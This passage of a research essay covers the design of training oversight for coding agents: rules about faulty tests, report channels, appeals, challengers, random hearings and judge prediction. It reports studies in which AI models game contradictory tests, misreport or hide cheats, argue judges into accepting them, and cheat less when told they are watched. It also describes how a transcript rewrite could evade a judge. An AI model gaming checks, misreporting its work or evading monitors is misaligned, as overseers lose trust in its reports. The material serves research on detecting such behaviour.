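A developer can give the agent a bare goal, such as passing all tests, or a rule that also covers conflicts between the tests and the task description. The longer rule takes more work to write, but it can greatly reduce cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the descriptions. Each task had one version in which a single test expected a wrong value and another in which two tests contradicted each other. No honest solution can pass either version, so any agent that passes has cheated. On short programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time under loose instructions, and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any flawed test. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85% to 33%.

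Newer models also respond to the wording of the rule. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven current models 20 small Python tasks, each with one faulty test. The instructions told the models to follow the specification and also said that a task is accepted when all tests pass. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while the other five models cheated in 65% to 100% of their attempts. Ozer and Nti then added to the instructions that the specification takes priority over a faulty test and that reporting the conflict is acceptable. With this addition, no model cheated in 280 attempts, whereas the five models had cheated in 88% of the comparable earlier attempts. Ozer and Nti added this condition after their main experiment, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

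A rule can still prove faulty after training has begun. Polymarket's clarifications caused trouble partly because they applied to bets that traders had already placed. If the developer numbers each version of a rule, the corrected version applies to new attempts, and the developer either judges the old ones again or discards them. All attempts in a GRPO group must be judged under the same version.

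### A way to report a faulty task

No developer can foresee every conflict, so the agent also needs a way to report one. Zhong and colleagues tested this on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their instructions told agents to stop at a flawed test, but in the main set-up agents had to continue for a fixed number of turns, with feedback after each failed submission. In a second set-up, an agent could submit a phrase that requested human help and immediately ended the task. On tasks with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original tasks fell only slightly.

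These models date from 2025, and the evidence on 2026 models comes from related tests. Ozer and Nti's agents left the faulty test failing and reported it in 279 of the 280 attempts with the added instruction. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports a small pilot with Qwen3.5-4B on tasks with a contradictory test. The model reported failure in all 12 runs when the instructions forbade editing the tests and asked it to say so if they could not all pass. Without that request, and with higher stakes in half the runs, it called the work done in 4 of 12, although it disclosed the problem each time.

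In training, the developer also has to decide how much to reward a report. The agent would report every task if any report received as much reward as a solution, but it would get more reward from a successful cheat if reports received none. The reward should therefore depend on whether the last-resort judge upholds the report. A judge who is right 95% of the time upholds 5% of false reports, so an agent that seeks reward would still report any task that it expects to solve less than 5% of the time. It would then get little practice on the hardest tasks.

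### When appeals become persuasion

An appeal could be a free-form argument or a pointer to something the judge can check. A free-form argument lets the agent explain an unusual but correct solution, but training then rewards whatever arguments persuade the judge. Suppose the agent in the example appeals every rejection and wins 95% of the hearings where its work is correct. Without a challenger, the appeals make the rulings worse than having no appeals if the agent also wins more than about 11% of the hearings where its work is wrong. If it wins 25% of those, *J* falls to 0.67.

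Models already make such arguments without being trained for appeals. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to stop Django from using outdated names for database settings, but a faulty test required the outdated name to take precedence. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that satisfied the test and justified it as "backward compatibility". Claude Opus 4, checking the work for cheating, accepted the excuse. In Ozer and Nti's study, GPT-5.6 made a temperature converter return the wrong value that a faulty test required, and called this a "calibration expectation" in its report.

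The developer can limit this by requiring each appeal to name a line of the rule, a test or an input for the judge to check directly. The judge also needs a record that the agent cannot edit. Ghosh kept a signed log of every command in a place the agent could not reach. In a scripted demonstration, one rewrite of the agent's transcript hid two commands from a simple stand-in for a judge, but the signed log still showed them. The demonstration shows a weakness that an agent could exploit, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 never altered its transcript in 40 runs.

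A penalty for lost appeals also discourages groundless ones. Only one in seven of the rejected attempts in the example is correct, so an agent that cannot tell whether its attempt is correct would win about 18% of its appeals. If the penalty is more than about 0.22 of the reward for accepted work, such an agent is better off not appealing. An agent that is 90% sure of its work would win 86% of its appeals, so it still has good reason to appeal. A higher penalty deters more groundless appeals, but it also deters agents that are right but unsure.

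### Paying a challenger

The challenger should be a different model from the agent, preferably from a different developer, and should earn its reward from successful challenges. A copy of the agent would be cheaper, but it would probably miss the agent's mistakes. In the example, the challenger wins about 70% of its cases. If the penalty for a failed challenge is twice the reward for a successful one, the challenger has to win two-thirds of its cases to break even, so its net reward is small.

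This margin disappears as the agent improves. If the number of wrong acceptances halves and the challenger behaves as before, the challenger wins only 56% of its cases. It then does better to stop challenging, which leaves the remaining errors uncorrected. The developer can keep challenging worthwhile by lowering the penalty for a failed challenge or planting known errors. A challenger trained this way may also learn to persuade the judge instead of finding errors, as critics in debate training did.

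The assumed 70% detection rate is plausible but depends on the task. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to look for cheating in agents' transcripts. The models caught 86–89% of the cheats on short programming problems but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. With a 42% detection rate, the example's *J* would end at 0.92 instead of 0.95.

Asking the agent for a report can make cheating much easier to detect. In Ghosh's main experiment, three Claude 5.5 models cheated 55 times on short problems with a wrong test by writing code to fit that test. Sonnet and Opus accounted for 52 of the cheats and never mentioned them in their visible text during the task. When asked for a final report, the models disclosed all 55. An AI judge that read only these reports caught every cheat and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. Fixed rules that used only the outside record caught 27 cheats.

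Other models are less candid. Ozer and Nti's agents wrote a report as part of their submission, and when they had cheated, only 30% of the reports clearly explained the conflict. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its attempts and never explained the conflict clearly, while Kimi K3 explained it clearly in 70 of its 83 cheating attempts. Training might make even the candid models less open, because if agents lost their reward for admitting that they cheated, training would favour reports that leave out the admission.

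### What random hearings are for

The challenger misses 12 of the 40 wrong acceptances in the example, and these may all use the same exploit. Random hearings give the developer a chance to find it. Suppose the last-resort judge hears a random 5% of the 871 uncontested rulings, or about 44 more cases. The chance of hearing at least one of the 12 is 46% in a single batch and 95% over five such batches.

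These hearings should not automatically overturn rulings, because about 98% of the uncontested rulings are right, while the judge is right only 95% of the time. On average, the judge would disagree with about three of the 44 rulings and would be wrong in two of those three cases. A second, separate hearing before any reversal would prevent most of these mistaken reversals.

Random hearings are more useful for measuring the error rate. Over many batches, the judge would reject 7% of the uncontested acceptances it hears. Correcting for the judge's errors with the formula that recovers an event's probability from rulings gives (0.07 − 0.05) / 0.90, or about 2.2%, the true share of wrong acceptances. If an exploit spread until 20% of these acceptances were wrong, the judge would reject 23%, and the developer would soon notice.

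Developers could also announce the hearings to deter cheating. In Ghosh's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 tasks without a notice, on 8 when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and on 6 when told that a person would review the work. Ozer and Nti told agents that a human auditor would review every file change. This lowered cheating from 95% to 43% for Kimi K3 and from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6, but made little or no difference for three other models. Two of these, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, considered the chance of being caught much more often in their reasoning but cheated about as often as they had without the notice. One Qwen agent edited a faulty test and reasoned that an auditor would understand.

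In both studies, a clear rule worked better than a warning. When Ghosh told Sonnet not to write special cases for tests, it cheated on 1 of the 60 tasks.

### Predicting a trusted judge

*Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a way to apply one trusted person's judgment to far more cases than that person could review. A moderator of an online discussion rules on a limited number of comments. A model learns to predict these rulings, partly from other users' judgments, and its predictions decide the remaining cases. In agent training, the last-resort judge would take the moderator's place and rule on a few randomly chosen cases. The model could use the first judge's ruling and the challenger's confidence as evidence.

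The predictor applies the trusted judge's standards to every case, but people or agents can manipulate it. On a forum, someone with many fake accounts could vote in a fixed pattern on obvious spam until the predictor associates the pattern with spam. They could then hide any comment they dislike by voting on it in the same pattern. An agent in training might find work that the predictor accepts but the trusted judge would reject, because the predictor has learned only from the kinds of work the judge has reviewed. The random hearings must therefore continue throughout training.

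*[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes an exploratory test in which human forecasters predicted one researcher's judgments. The sample was small, and its authors consider no single result highly robust.

Deep Funding, a project that Buterin inspired, uses a similar method to divide money among the open-source software projects that Ethereum depends on. According to Gitcoin's *Deep Funding*, AI models propose a share for every project, and a human jury checks a sample. The models that best match the jury's answers determine the shares of all projects.

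*Deep Funding* (Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta) turns this competition into a market, where traders bet on the score that a jury would give a project. In part of the design, a bet counts only if the jury actually scores that project. Traders do not know which projects the jury will score, so they have to treat every project as if it might be chosen.

The argument that these prices predict the jury's scores for unheard projects depends on choosing projects for hearings at random. But the proposal also selects projects whose prices fluctuate, or for which someone pays for a hearing. Suppose a project is equally likely to deserve a score of 0.8 or 0.4, and its chance of a hearing is 10% if it deserves 0.8 and 30% if it deserves 0.4. The average score in a hearing is then 0.5, although the project's expected score is 0.6, and traders would bet on 0.5. A predictor in training would have the same problem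 if it learned only from contested cases, so it also needs randomly chosen ones.

Yeung and colleagues also suggest choosing jurors late or hiding their identities to keep traders from betting on jurors' biases. Traders then cannot anticipate the quirks of particular jurors, but can still anticipate a bias that most of the likely jurors share. An AI judge's biases are even harder to hide from an agent in training.

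The jury has been hard to run. According to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, 45 jurors made about 650 comparisons in the first nine months or so. They disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects was more valuable. They also exaggerated differences. Their median answer was that one project was worth five times as much as the other, while the values that best fitted all the answers implied a median ratio of 1.8. After a better tool launched publicly, only about 20 people completed the full process in roughly three months. Most useful answers came from personal requests, and the main obstacle was motivation.

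The new tool also shows jurors which project an AI model would choose and by what margin. This gives them a reference point, but it makes the jury a less independent check on AI models. A last-resort judge in training should give its opinion before it sees anyone else's. If the developer uses several such judges, it should not follow UMA in rewarding them for agreeing with one another. It could pay human judges a flat fee and check their work by occasionally giving them cases with known answers.

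### Training only on final rulings

Waiting for a hearing delays the whole group that a contested attempt belongs to, because GRPO needs every ruling in a group before it can compute any weight. If the 129 contested attempts fall at random into groups of eight, about two-thirds of the groups contain at least one. The developer can wait for the rulings, which may take days with human judges, or leave the contested attempts out.

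In the example, leaving out all the contested cases would also give a *J* of 0.95 for the remaining attempts, without any hearings. But this figure holds only if the agent and the challenger keep contesting honestly, and they would have no reason to, since the agent could erase any rejection by appealing it and the challenger could erase any acceptance the same way. A compromise is to hear a random quarter of the contested cases, discard the rest, and multiply the rewards and penalties in the heard cases by four. That would take about 32 hearings. It would also remove many of the cases that are hardest for the cheap judge, so the agent would learn less from them.

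A training experiment shows how much harm accepting unconfirmed answers can do. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had a model attempt each of 7,500 mathematics problems eight times and took its most common answer as a proposal. Software then tried to confirm the proposal with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Attempts with that answer earned a reward if the software succeeded. When it failed, the answer might be wrong, or the software might have been unable to translate the problem or find a proof. The researchers compared several ways of handling these unconfirmed cases, and the table gives the average scores on nine benchmarks.

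| Reward when the answer is unconfirmed | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the most common answer anyway | 28.3% | 30.6% | 34.2% |
| Give no reward to any attempt | 33.5% | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Favour the less common answers | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| For comparison: true answers for all problems | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |

Rewarding unconfirmed answers seriously harmed both Qwen models, which ended up unable to solve any problem from two recent mathematics competitions. Llama was hardly affected. Withholding the reward avoided most of the damage. The method that worked best slightly penalises the most common answer and favours other answers that several attempts share.

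Chen and colleagues' Lean-based judge approved fewer wrong answers than an AI judge, but it also rejected more correct ones. Of the answers it approved, 15.5% were wrong, compared with 24.1% for the AI judge. It rejected 12% of the correct answers, while the AI judge rejected 3.9%. This is the closest training experiment to the procedure described here, but it has no appeals. The check runs once for every group, whether or not anyone would have contested the answer.

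### Do prompted habits survive training?

The results on faulty tests and auditor notices all come from prompting models without further training. Training on bad rulings can overcome the habits seen in those results. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded cheating, and its cheating rate on the short problems from ImpossibleBench rose from 3% to 38%.

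They then tried to protect the model by first training it to follow a set of written principles, one of which was never to game an evaluation. The protected models still learned to cheat on coding tasks. Continuing to reward them for following the principles during later training did not reduce the cheating. AI monitors also caught a smaller share of the protected models' cheats than of the original model's.

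A related experiment suggests how appeals could go wrong in training. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. When the models with written principles gave harmful answers, they first reasoned 92% of the time that the principles did not apply. In one case, the reason given was that the weapon was small. The original model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers. An agent that learns to reason around a rule this way could use the same arguments in an appeal.

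*Learning to Adjudicate* (2026) uses GRPO to train the judge in a hearing, where it questions several expert models about relevance in online shopping and then rules. The expert models can revise their reports, but their weights stay fixed, so the experiment does not show how they would behave if they were rewarded for favourable rulings. Kenton and colleagues did train a solver and a critic together, which resembles the challenge step. There appears to be no published training run in which the agent can appeal a rejection and loses reward if the appeal fails, so nobody yet knows whether agents would appeal as selectively as the example assumes.
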